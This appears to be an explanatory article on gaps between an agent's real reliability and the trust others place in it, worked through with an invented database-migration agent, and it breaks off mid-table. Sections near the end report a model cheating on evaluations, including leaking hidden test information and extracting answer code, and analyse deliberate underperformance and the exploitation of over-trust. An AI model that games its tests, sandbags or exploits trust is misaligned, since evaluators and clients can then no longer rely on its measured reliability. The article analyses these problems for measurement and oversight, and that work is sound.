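# Gaps between an agent's actual and perceived trustworthiness, and how a trusted agent closes or exploits them

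## Reliability, trust, self-assessment and believed trust

A multi-agent system is a collection of actors, whether people, programs or both, that pursue goals in a shared environment and can help or hinder one another. In the study of these systems, trust is the attitude that one agent, the trustor, takes towards another, the trustee, when leaving it a task. Most research on trust is about whom the trustor should rely on. A smaller body of work, much of it by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of the Italian National Research Council, is about what the trustee gains from being trusted, how much it knows about that trust, and what it may do when others trust it more or less than its real quality warrants.

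In an invented example, a software agent migrates databases, moving each client's records from one database system to another. Its clients are other software agents that cannot do this themselves. For ordinary jobs, 70 migrations in 100 go as the client expects, with every record in place, unaltered and on time. The clients put the chance of success at 90 percent. The agent assumes 85 percent when it plans, and it believes the clients' estimate is 80 percent.

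Four quantities describe the situation. The actual reliability R is the probability that the trustee does a given task as expected, under given conditions; here R = 0.70. Trust T is the trustor's estimate of R, here 0.90. Self-assessment S is the trustee's own estimate of R, here 0.85. Believed trust M is the trustee's estimate of T, here 0.80. When T lies above R the trustor over-trusts, and when T lies below R it under-trusts, so the clients over-trust the migration agent by 0.20. (How anyone could learn these numbers is a separate problem, since R is a long-run frequency and the other three are estimates that some agent holds.)

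This literature builds on the belief-desire-intention model, a standard design for software agents, in which a belief is any revisable representation of the world that the agent acts on. Speaking of a program's "estimate" or "belief" therefore assumes nothing about whether it has an inner life.

### Competence and willingness

R combines the trustee's ability to do the task with its willingness to attempt it, and either can fail without the other. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, give each a degree between 0 and 1 and multiply the two. The product works as a probability if ability means the chance of success given a real attempt, and willingness means the chance of a real attempt. Willingness in this sense also applies to programs. If the owner of the migration agent has configured it to drop small jobs whenever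 the load is high, its willingness towards small clients is low, however well it moves data.

Trustees can have an R of 0.70 for very different reasons. One always tries and succeeds seven times in ten. Another would succeed at every job it tried, but it makes a real attempt at only seven in ten. Better software would help the first, but a penalty clause would not.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, turned this difference into a general objection. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a subjective probability. But the probability has to be based on beliefs about the trusted agent. A father who worries about the boy seeing his daughter home asks his son about the boy's upbringing and character, not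 for a probability. A theory that starts from the probability cannot explain why the boy's character matters and the colour of his car does not. They add that any theory of persuasion, deception or reputation is empty without an account of the beliefs behind the probability, because those are ways of influencing the beliefs.

The objection applies to T as defined above. Suppose a trustee always tries and succeeds 70 percent of the time, while the trustor puts its ability at 0.875 and its willingness at 0.80. T is the product, 0.70, which equals R even though both beliefs are wrong. If the trustor then adds a penalty for skipped jobs to the contract and concludes that willingness has risen to 1, T rises to 0.875 while R stays at 0.70. A single figure for T is therefore enough to state the size of an error at a given moment, but it is a poor guide to how new information or a new contract will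 change that error.

A degree of trust is also different from a decision to rely on someone. As Castelfranchi and Falcone point out, the degree varies continuously, while the decision is yes or no and depends on a threshold that reflects the stakes and the trustor's attitude to risk. A client that hires at any T above 0.75 will hire the migration agent at 0.90 but would not have hired it at 0.70, so the over-trust changes the decision. A client with a threshold of 0.60 would hire the agent either way, though the over-trust may still affect the price.

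### Reliable at what, for whom, and when

Reliability (R) can change with the trustee, the task, the trustor or the conditions. People speak of "the reliability" of an agent as if it belonged to the agent alone, like its size.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 article defines a task as an action and the state of the world it should bring about, though the action can be left unspecified. A client that wants its records moved to the new system by any method sets an easier task than one that requires a particular method and no interruption of service. The article also treats an agent's power to do a task as specific to a context and a time.

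Conditions can matter more than anything else about the trustee. Suppose a migration agent succeeds with 90% of small databases and 50% of large ones. On an even mix, its R is 0.70. A client that owns only small databases and puts T at 0.90 is exactly right. If the same client keeps T at 0.90 for its first large database, it over-trusts by 0.40, even though neither the agent nor the client's opinion of it has changed. A claim that somebody over-trusts an agent therefore means little without a description of the jobs.

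It is less obvious that R should depend on the trustor. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) derives this from a 1995 model of trust in organisations, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability covers the skills that matter in a given domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Ability depends only on the trustee, but benevolence and integrity also depend on who the trustor is. For example, a migration agent that belongs to a retailer might handle a hospital's records faithfully and a rival retailer's records less faithfully.

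R can even depend on M. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, measured both the truster's confidence and the trustee's belief about that confidence, and found that people tend to fulfil trust because they believe the other person trusts them. For such trustees, the four quantities are not independent, because a change in what they think others expect of them changes how they perform.

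### Trust as a belief about trustworthiness

The paper by Centeio Jorge and colleagues is mainly an attempt to write these relations down. They write TW_y(x) for the trustworthiness of agent y towards agent x, and B_x for what x believes. Trust is then

T(x,y) = B_x(TW_y(x)).

Robbins (2016), working in sociology, defines trust in much the same way, as a belief about another person's trustworthiness in a specific matter. Because a belief can be false, this definition allows for a gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness. If trust were simply the act of relying on someone, it could turn out well or badly, but there would be no belief to compare with the person's actual trustworthiness.

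For a human h and an artificial agent a, the human's trust in the agent is B_h(TW_a(h)), and the agent's estimate of that trust is the nested belief B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))). The paper's example is a car that either a person or the software can drive. Normally the person drives and follows the software's instructions, and the software takes over when it recognises danger. To decide when to take over, the software must predict whether the driver will follow an instruction, and a driver who thinks the software is stupid may well ignore it. So the software's trust in the driver depends partly on its estimate of the driver's trust in the software.

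The four quantities translate directly when the client takes the place of h. The third column gives their names in Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 article.

| Quantity | Written with beliefs | Name on the trustee's side | Migration agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | TW_a(h) | real trustworthiness | 0.70 |
| T | B_h(TW_a(h)) | degree of trust | 0.90 |
| S | B_a(TW_a(h)) | self-trust | 0.85 |
| M | B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) | believed degree of trust | 0.80 |

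The translation is close but not perfect, because the two groups combine the components of trustworthiness differently. Centeio Jorge and colleagues take a weighted sum of ability, benevolence and integrity, each relative to a task and an environment, so a highly able trustee with no benevolence or integrity still gets a respectable score. A product of ability and willingness fits R better, because R is meant to be the probability that the task gets done, and the product is zero for a trustee that will never attempt the task.

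Trust in an agent is appropriate, on their definition, when it corresponds to that agent's trustworthiness: T = R. Their formal condition asks for more:

T(h,a) ≡ B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) ≡ B_h(TW_a(h)) ≡ TW_a(h).

In the four letters, this is written M = T = R, and a further expression adds S = R. The human's trust is appropriate whenever T = R. The other equalities describe what the agent must know to keep it appropriate. Suppose that R, T and M are all 0.70 and S is 0.85. The client's trust is exactly right, but the agent would conclude from S and M that the client undervalues it. If it tried to correct this, it would create over-trust.

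The condition presupposes a criterion for the appropriate level of a belief, which the authors call difficult to formalize and measure, and they did not evaluate the expressions. The condition is best read as a specification for designers.

Two of their inequalities, numbered 7 and 8, also need correcting before anyone builds on them. As printed, with an upward arrow for over-trust and a downward one for under-trust, they are

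B_a(TW_a(h)) > B_a(TW_h(a)) → T(a,h) ↑

B_a(TW_a(h)) < B_a(TW_h(a)) → T(a,h) ↓

On the left stands the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness. On the right stands its belief about the *human's* trustworthiness, which by the paper's own definition is the agent's trust in the human. The surrounding prose mostly has a different comparison in view. It begins by asking that the agent's trustworthiness and the human's trust in the agent be similar, and it ends by asking that the agent's belief about itself match its belief about what the human believes. (One sentence in between does follow the printed formula.)

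The difference affects which cases count as over-trust. Suppose the car's software rates its own trustworthiness at 0.95 and the driver's at 0.60, and the driver's actual trustworthiness is also 0.60. Under Inequality 7, the software over-trusts the driver, although its trust in the driver is exactly right. Whether that trust is appropriate depends on the driver's actual trustworthiness, which the inequality leaves out.

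Repairing this requires both replacing the right-hand term with the nested belief and reversing the arrows. The trust at issue then becomes the human's trust in the agent, T(h,a). If the agent rates itself higher than it thinks the human rates it, then as far as the agent can tell, the human trusts it too little. In terms of the four letters, S > M points to under-trust and S < M to over-trust.

The repaired test is still only as accurate as S and M. The migration agent has S = 0.85 and M = 0.80, so it would conclude that its clients under-trust it by 0.05, when they actually over-trust it by 0.20. The sign is wrong because of two modest errors, a self-assessment that is too high and an estimate of the clients' trust that is too low. An honest agent acting on these figures would try to raise its clients' trust, and any success would increase their over-trust.

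### Being needed and being trusted

A trustee has its own reasons to care about T. *Trust and relational capital* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2011) treats the trust an agent receives as that agent's asset, its relational capital, and as a form of power. The paper starts from the dependence network, a map of who needs whom for what. One agent depends on another for a task when it lacks the power to do the task and the other has it. This dependence is objective and holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. But agents act on the dependence they believe in, and they can be wrong in either direction. An agent can pay for help it did not need, or fail to see that help was available.

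Mutual dependence makes exchange possible. For example, the migration agent may need computing time that some of its clients can spare. The 2022 article measures an agent's bargaining potential by adding up a contribution from each possible partner that depends on it. Each contribution is the partner's ability to supply what the agent needs, multiplied by the agent's ability to supply what the partner needs, and divided by one plus the number of rivals who also want something from that partner. Suppose two clients each have an ability of 0.9 to supply computing time, and the agent has an ability of 0.70 to migrate their data and is fully willing to do so. The agent has no rivals for the first client, which contributes 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. It has two rivals for the second, which contributes a third as much, 0.21. The agent's bargaining potential is therefore 0.84.

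This total counts the agent's real ability, but its partners bargain based on what they believe about that ability. According to the paper, an agent's real negotiating power therefore depends on how trustworthy others perceive it to be. Replacing the agent's T of 0.70 with the clients' T of 0.90 raises the total to 1.08. If the clients' T were zero, the total would also be zero, however badly they needed their data moved.

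An agent can be needed without being trusted. People who believe they depend on an agent already believe it is competent, but they may not believe it is willing, which trust also requires. Suppose only one agent can still read an obsolete database format, and its clients suspect it of keeping copies of what it reads. They know that they need it and that it is able to do the work, but they leave their data where it is. Marzo and Castelfranchi (2013) make the general point in *Trust as Individual Asset in a Network* that an agent's negotiating power does not improve when others strongly need it but do not trust it.

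That seems slightly too strong. A client whose old system shuts down on Friday may well pay an agent it gives a 30 percent chance of succeeding, if the alternative is to lose everything. Need does matter once there is a little trust to multiply it by. But only unusually desperate need makes up for a low T, and most clients can wait, look elsewhere or go without.

Marzo and Castelfranchi name two benefits of being trusted. Others are more likely to seek or accept the agent as a partner in exchange or cooperation, and the agent gets a better price or contract. The monetary value of these benefits depends on the market and the risk of exposure. Both benefits depend on T, and R affects them only by shaping what others believe.

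The same chapter distinguishes relational capital from social capital, the benefit a whole community draws from widespread trust among its members. The two can conflict because an individual member may do best when others concentrate their trust on it instead of spreading it widely. For example, a migration agent gains if clients come to doubt its competitors, but clients as a group gain nothing unless the doubts are deserved.

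Relational capital consists of other agents' beliefs, so its owner can misjudge how much it has. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 article measures this capital by summing the degrees of trust of everyone in the network, and it gives a parallel sum for what the trustee believes those degrees to be. With ten clients like the ones described, the migration agent holds 9.0 units of trust, which is 1.0 more than it believes it has and 2.0 more than the 7.0 its real reliability would justify.

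Researchers studying the trustee's side noticed such discrepancies early but have done little with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone included a section titled "Strategic Behavior of the Trustee" in the relational capital chapter of their book *Trust Theory* (2010). In a 2022 article, under the same heading, they observe that the trust others place in an agent often differs from the trust the agent believes they place in it, and that both can differ from how trustworthy the agent thinks it is. Marzo and Castelfranchi had already written that differences between others' trust in an agent and the agent's view of itself can deeply influence the strategic actions open to it. They did not test this, but proposed laboratory experiments with people and simulations with software agents as future work.

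## Measuring each quantity and finding the gap

Experiments of that kind need a number for each of the four quantities. R comes from checked outcomes, T from the trustor, and S and M from the trustee. All four numbers must refer to the same kind of job.

### Actual reliability

To measure R, a tester samples the jobs clients actually send, lets the agent do them, and has an independent checker compare the records before and after. Client acceptance is a poor substitute because clients can miss lost records. Suppose 14 of 20 migrations pass the check.

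The raw success rate is 0.70, but 20 jobs leave a good deal of doubt about the long-run rate. A Beta distribution expresses that doubt as a curve showing how plausible each value of R is. If the tester starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after r successes and s failures

mean = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(r + s + 3).

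For 14 successes and 6 failures, the mean is 15/22, or 0.68, and the standard deviation is about 0.10. The chance that R exceeds the clients' figure of 0.90 is about 0.3 percent, so 20 jobs are enough to show that these clients over-trust the agent. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more jobs. For example, estimating R to within 0.05, at two standard deviations, takes roughly 340.

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used the same formula to build a rating system for online markets. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 0.8. They call this the most likely value, but it is the mean, and the most likely value is 7/8. Their r and s are amounts of customer satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and they say no objective reputation exists behind the ratings. With these inputs, the formula summarises what clients think, which is closer to T than to R. It estimates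 R only when someone has checked the outcomes.

The estimator also assumes that the chance of success stays fixed (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). In the earlier mix of small and large databases, nine successes in ten small jobs and five in ten large ones give separate estimates of 0.83 and 0.50, while the pooled estimate of 0.68 is accurate for neither. The trustee may also change over time, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of each result every time a newer one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight never exceeds that of ten jobs, so the estimate follows changes but stays about as imprecise as one based on ten jobs.

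A tester who records attempts as well as successes can also separate willingness from ability. If the agent made a real attempt at 16 of the 20 jobs and completed 14, its willingness was 0.80 and its ability 0.875. *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) proposes similar observable cues for human trustees, such as performance for ability and the number of abandoned tasks for commitment. The proposal is based on earlier literature and a preliminary user study, so these cues are candidates more than a validated scale.

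### Trust

The simplest way to measure T is to ask the client how likely the agent is to complete the next job. But the client risks nothing by answering, so it may give a polite figure or one it has hardly thought about. Delegation is better evidence because the client has something to lose if the agent fails.

Suppose a client gains g if the job succeeds, loses l if it fails, and gets zero if it does not delegate. Delegating is worth T × g − (1 − T) × l, which is at least zero only when

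T ≥ l/(g + l).

With g = 1 and l = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so a client that delegates has a T of at least 0.8. For a second offer with l = 19, the threshold is 0.95, so a client that accepts the first offer but refuses the second has a T between 0.8 and 0.95. The migration agent's clients, whose T is 0.90, would accept the first and refuse the second.

The inference can fail if the client loses something by keeping the job. If that loss is c, the threshold falls to (l − c)/(g + l). A client whose old system is about to shut down might have c = 3. It would then delegate at any T above 0.2, so its decision would show that it needs the help but would be only weak evidence of trust.

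The other is the client's attitude to risk. A client that dislikes risk needs a T above 0.8 before it delegates at these stakes. Its acceptance still shows that T is at least 0.8, but its refusal doesn't show that T is lower, since a client with a T of 0.85 might also refuse. Collecting both stated probabilities and choices from the same client helps the tester see at which stated probability it starts to accept.

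*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used this combination on language models betting on their own success. Each model received nine coding contracts in sequence, which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. At these stakes, a risk-neutral agent accepts when its chance of success is above 0.5. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions, so the models' choices were closely tied to the probabilities they stated. The thresholds also implied that every model was averse to risk. Some of that aversion may come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract on which they were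 not confident. A client working under a cautious company policy would produce the same pattern, and an observer who saw only its refusals would put its T too low.

### Self-assessment

To measure S, the tester asks the trustee for its chance of success before each job, including jobs it would rather decline, and compares the answers with the outcomes. With AI systems, the tester has to make sure the estimate comes before the work. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning when they asked about short programming problems, because a reasoning model could solve the problem first and then report how the solution looked. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, let the estimating agent read the program files but not run or change anything. Their estimator was a separate run of the same model that did the work, so their S is a model's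 estimate of how agents built on that model will do.

A trustee's forecasts are calibrated when its predicted chances of success match how often it succeeds. For example, 85 percent of the jobs it rates at 0.85 should succeed. The migration agent rates every job at 0.85 but completes 14 of 20, or 70 percent, so it is overconfident by 0.15.

Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a trustee can meet it by quoting its average for every job. The Brier score takes in more. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower is better. For the 20 migrations, with nine successes on small databases and five on large ones, three ways of forecasting give these scores:

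| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.85 for every job | 0.2325 |
| 0.70 for every job | 0.21 |
| 0.90 for small databases, 0.50 for large | 0.17 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes the overconfidence and lowers the score by 0.15², or 0.0225. The third row improves on the second in discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, but not in calibration. Researchers often report discrimination on its own as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This figure is 0.5 for the first two rows and 0.74 for the third.

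The distinction matters when trying to improve S, as an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues shows. They asked reviewing agents to look for bugs in a finished program before estimating how likely it was to work. For one model, GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates by 0.11 on programs that worked and by 0.12 on programs that did not. The average estimate moved closer to the truth, but the model got no better at identifying the bad programs, so the correction doesn't help a client decide which jobs to check by hand.

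The Brier score also gives the trustee a reason to be honest. If its real belief is q and it reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. This only works if nothing else depends on the report. A trustee whose clients read the forecast before they hire may gladly accept a worse score in return for more business.

### Believed trust

To measure M, the trustee predicts the client's written rating without seeing it. Both answer the same question about the same job. The client should know that the trustee will never see its individual answer, or politeness will raise T.

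Organisational psychologists call M "felt trust", but they have not measured it well. *Felt trust* (de Jong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 121 studies and reported that 17 percent did not define the concept and over a third defined it in circular terms. Some studies labelled it "being trusted", which is a name for T. Because 79 percent measured whether employees felt trusted by their leader, there are few results for other trustees, let alone for software.

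Campagna, Dirks and colleagues (2020) studied the accuracy of M directly, with leaders as the trustees and employees as the trustors. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Leaders use shortcut to assess who trusts them* (2020), the study took place in a state corrections department and a nonprofit caregiving organisation, and the leaders were "at best moderately accurate".

A trustee's guesses about its clients' T can be accurate in their order or in their average level. Suppose three clients have T of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. A trustee that guesses 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 has the order right but every level too low by 0.10, so it will undersell itself to all three. A trustee that guesses 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 has the average right but the order backwards, so it will reassure the client that needs it least. A study that reports only a correlation will miss the first error, and one that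 reports only an average difference will miss the second.

The trustee's offers are also evidence about M. If an offer takes effort to prepare, and its terms only make sense to clients with a T of at least 0.8, a trustee that keeps making it presumably expects to find such clients.

### The gap the trustee can see

An outside auditor who has T and R can subtract one from the other. The trustee has only S and M, and the gap it sees is M − S. Adding and subtracting T and R shows how its view relates to the true gap:

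M − S = (T − R) + (M − T) − (S − R).

The first term on the right is the true gap. The second is the trustee's error about its clients' trust, and the third is its error about itself. For the migration agent this gives

−0.05 = 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.15.

The two errors together outweigh the over-trust, which is why the agent sees a gap with the wrong sign and advertises.

Correcting either error would give the gap the right sign. If the agent studied its test results and lowered S to 0.70, it would see a gap of +0.10. If it surveyed its clients and raised M to 0.90, it would see +0.05. It needs both corrections to see the full +0.20.

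The identity also shows a weakness in the advice of Centeio Jorge and colleagues to match S with M. Matching them makes M − S zero, but the true gap then equals (S − R) − (M − T), which can take any value. An agent that assumes its clients see it as it sees itself will always have S equal to M, whatever the true gap. The advice is safe only for an agent that has already checked S and M against outside evidence.

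The table lists the main combinations, with invented figures, for a trustee that wants its clients to have an accurate view.

| True gap (T − R) | Seen gap (M − S) | R, T, S, M | What the trustee does | Effect on the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.70, 0.90 | Warns clients about its limits | Over-trust shrinks |
| +0.20 | 0 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | Nothing | Over-trust persists |
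| +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | Advertises | Over-trust grows |
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.85, 0.70 | Advertises | Over-trust appears |
| 0 | +0.15 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.85 | Warns clients about its limits | Under-trust appears |
| −0.20 | +0.05 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | Plays down its skill | Under-trust grows |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.90, 0.70 | Advertises or offers proof | Under-trust shrinks |

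A trustee with worse intentions can also misjudge the gap. It can deliberately exploit over-trust only when it sees a positive gap, so in the third row the clients' money is safe from deliberate abuse, though not from honest overselling. In the fifth row, such a trustee would try to exploit excess trust that does not exist, and a client with an accurate T is more likely to catch it.

### When the trustee can game the test

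All of this assumes that somebody can measure R, and a capable trustee can interfere with the measurement. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR usually reports a 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The time horizon measures ability more than R, but like R it is estimated by counting successes and failures.

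The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, it hid code that revealed information about the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software setup.

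The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is also far outside the test's range, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

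The migration agent's estimated success rate depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose that in 5 of its 14 successes it had found the checker's list of expected records and copied it. Counting those five as failures gives a Beta mean of 0.45, discarding them gives 0.59, and counting them as successes gives 0.68. They should count as failures for R, because a client who expects a migration has not received one. But this understates ability if the agent could have done some of the five jobs honestly. Discarding them would estimate ability fairly only if the agent cheated on a random selection of jobs, and an agent has most reason to cheat on the hard ones. METR ran into a version of this problem when discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

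Even the strict rule works only for cheating that the tester detects. If the tester catches three of the five copied migrations, the agent gets credit for 11 successes when it earned nine. The tester also can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed rate of cheating, because METR thinks the rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible fallback, but the scores came from OpenAI, the model's maker. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

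A trustee can also underperform on a test deliberately. If it predicts failure and then fails on purpose, it earns a perfect Brier score. Hitting a particular low score is harder because, as Barkan and colleagues note, it takes accurate self-knowledge. Suppose the migration agent wants to appear 60 percent reliable and believes it succeeds 85 percent of the time. It makes a real attempt at 71 percent of the jobs (0.60/0.85) and fails the rest on purpose. But it actually succeeds at only 70 percent of the jobs it attempts, so it scores about 49 percent. An overconfident agent that hides its ability this way will score lower than it intended, which may expose it.

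Testers can make a test harder to game by making it resemble ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) describes a method from OpenAI's report on the model, in which researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new one respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This measurement comes closer to R as clients experience it, provided that the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. Apollo Research, which also tested it, found that it mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did, which could mean that it recognised fewer tests or that it had stopped mentioning them.

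## Why trust and self-assessment go wrong before the work starts

A client that cannot run such tests has to judge an agent by what it can see. Trust researchers call the hidden qualities that affect an agent's trustworthiness its krypta, and the observable signs of them its manifesta. Centeio Jorge and colleagues apply the two terms to software that has to judge a human teammate. The software cannot observe integrity directly, but it can count how often the person's actions fail to match their words. To estimate benevolence, it can check whether the person helps one agent more than the others. That takes time, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that benevolence is hard to observe at a first meeting. A sign can also have several causes. Someone who abandons a task may lack commitment, or may have decided that the reward wasn't worth the effort.

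### What a visible sign is worth

The value of a sign depends on how often unreliable agents show it too. Suppose half of all migration agents succeed at 90 percent of jobs and the other half at 50 percent, so a client that knows nothing else should put T at 0.70. Suppose also that 90 percent of the good agents send clear progress reports, and 30 percent of the poor ones do. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an agent with clear reports is a good one is

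(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and T rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The client has reasoned correctly, but its trust level, T = 0.80, is right only on average across all the agents that send clear reports. It is 0.10 too low for each good agent and 0.30 too high for each poor one.

The average also goes wrong once the sign becomes easy to produce. If software now writes the reports, and 90 percent of the poor agents send them too, the reports no longer help tell good agents from poor ones, and T should return to 0.70. A client that still uses the old frequencies will keep T at 0.80.

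Language models have made several familiar signs of trustworthiness easy to produce. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a survey from the multi-agent systems community, point out that agents can express confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without having demonstrated competence. Users may then rely on errors that an agent states confidently. An agent that tends to agree with its user can also reinforce mistakes it should correct. Explanations may not solve these problems, because a fluent one may make users more likely to accept an answer while leaving out factors that influenced it.

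More accurate models do not necessarily report their confidence more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence. So a user who has learned how to interpret one model's "90 percent sure" can't assume that the same words from a more accurate model deserve more trust.

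### Evidence from other tasks and other people

Clients often have a solid record to go on, but for a different task. Suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of migrations on average, but at only 60 percent of attempts to repair a damaged database. In both tasks, agents' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. The best linear prediction for repair is then

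predicted R for repair = 0.60 + 0.5 × (R for migration − 0.80).

For an agent with an R of 0.90 at migration, this gives 0.65. A client that carries the 0.90 over unchanged will over-trust such agents by 0.25 on average. Of that, 0.20 comes from ignoring that repair is harder for everyone, and 0.05 from assuming that an agent's lead in one skill transfers fully to another. If the new task is much easier than the old one, a client that keeps the old score will under-trust the agent.

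Clients may also misjudge which tasks are harder for an AI agent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) notes that language models can easily do tasks that people find difficult, and struggle with tasks that people find mundane. A client that watches an AI agent do something impressive may conclude that the agent can be trusted with simpler jobs, which would be a fair inference about a person.

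Some parts of trustworthiness should carry over better than others. Integrity rests on general principles, so honesty in migration is some evidence of honesty in repair. Benevolence towards one trustor may extend to that trustor's other jobs, but it is weak evidence of how the trustee will treat anyone else.

This limits the value of hearsay. A recommendation from a client whom the agent favours can be accurate for that client but too generous for a stranger. Hearsay also makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three colleagues each tell a client that an agent succeeded at seven jobs out of eight, but all three have heard about the same eight jobs. With the Beta formula, eight jobs give a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Treating them as 24 separate jobs gives 0.85 and 0.07. The mean rises only slightly, but the client becomes far too sure of it. One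 further failure should lower T by 0.07 but lowers it by only 0.03.

### Inflated ratings

Published ratings have a large audience, so a client may hesitate to write a bad one. It may not want to hurt the trustee, or it may expect to need the trustee again. Suppose clients report every success truthfully but also describe a share k of the failures as successes. The reported success rate is then

q = R + k(1 − R).

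With k = 0.6, an agent with an R of 0.70 appears to have an R of 0.88, and one with an R of 0.90 appears to have an R of 0.96. Both look better than they are, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. The reduced difference is harder to repair than the inflated values.

A reader who knows the leniency k can correct the inflated rating q by computing R = (q − k)/(1 − k). But when k is 0.6, this divides by 0.4, so any random error in q becomes two and a half times as large, and the reader needs about six times as many ratings for the same precision. Most readers won't know k anyway. If leniency rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over some years, the agent's rating climbs from 0.76 to 0.88 while its work stays the same. A reader who corrects with the old k would calculate R as 0.85 instead of 0.70, and over-trust the agent by 0.15.

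### Rating the agent for one's own results

Even clients with first-hand experience of an agent can confuse what it did with how things turned out. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, tested for this with data from two earlier experiments in which participants searched a series of possibly dangerous places with a simulated robot. The robot entered each place first and recommended for or against protective gear, and the participant then decided whether to follow the advice. A participant who entered a dangerous place without the gear died in the simulation.

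The experimenters scripted the robot's sensor readings, so every participant with the same version of the robot received the same sequence of good and bad advice. Differences in their results came from their own decisions to follow or ignore it. Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. Gurney and colleagues tested whether a participant's share of correct decisions predicted those ratings, controlling for the version of the robot and how often the participant had followed its advice.

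Participants in both experiments rated the robot as more benevolent when more decisions were correct, even though the robot had done nothing different. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rise of 0.126 points in perceived benevolence in the first experiment (24 decisions, 199 participants in this analysis) and 0.100 points in the second (45 decisions, 159 participants). The number of correct decisions predicted perceived integrity only in the first experiment. The evidence on perceived ability was weak in the second experiment, and too few people in the first had completed the ability questions for a useful test.

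Gurney and colleagues suspect that participants projected their feelings about the mission onto the robot, but they say they cannot identify the mental process from their data. The result is a correlation from experiments designed for a different purpose. Another possible explanation is that people who understood the robot's explanations better both made better decisions and liked the robot more. Under either explanation, two users can form different opinions of an agent that treated them identically.

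### Promises and hidden doubts

Before a job starts, the trustee often tells the client what to expect. Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, treat a promise as a message that informs others about an outcome without necessarily obliging the promiser to bring it about. Recipients decide what to expect based on their trust in the promiser, and they usually revise that trust after judging how reliable the promise was.

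So a client can hold a badly wrong expectation until the job is over, and the reasons vary. In each of the three invented cases below, a migration agent has agreed to migrate a large database. Its R for the job is 0.50, but the client expects success with probability 0.90.

| The agent | R | S | Chance it states | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hides its doubt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| is overconfident | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
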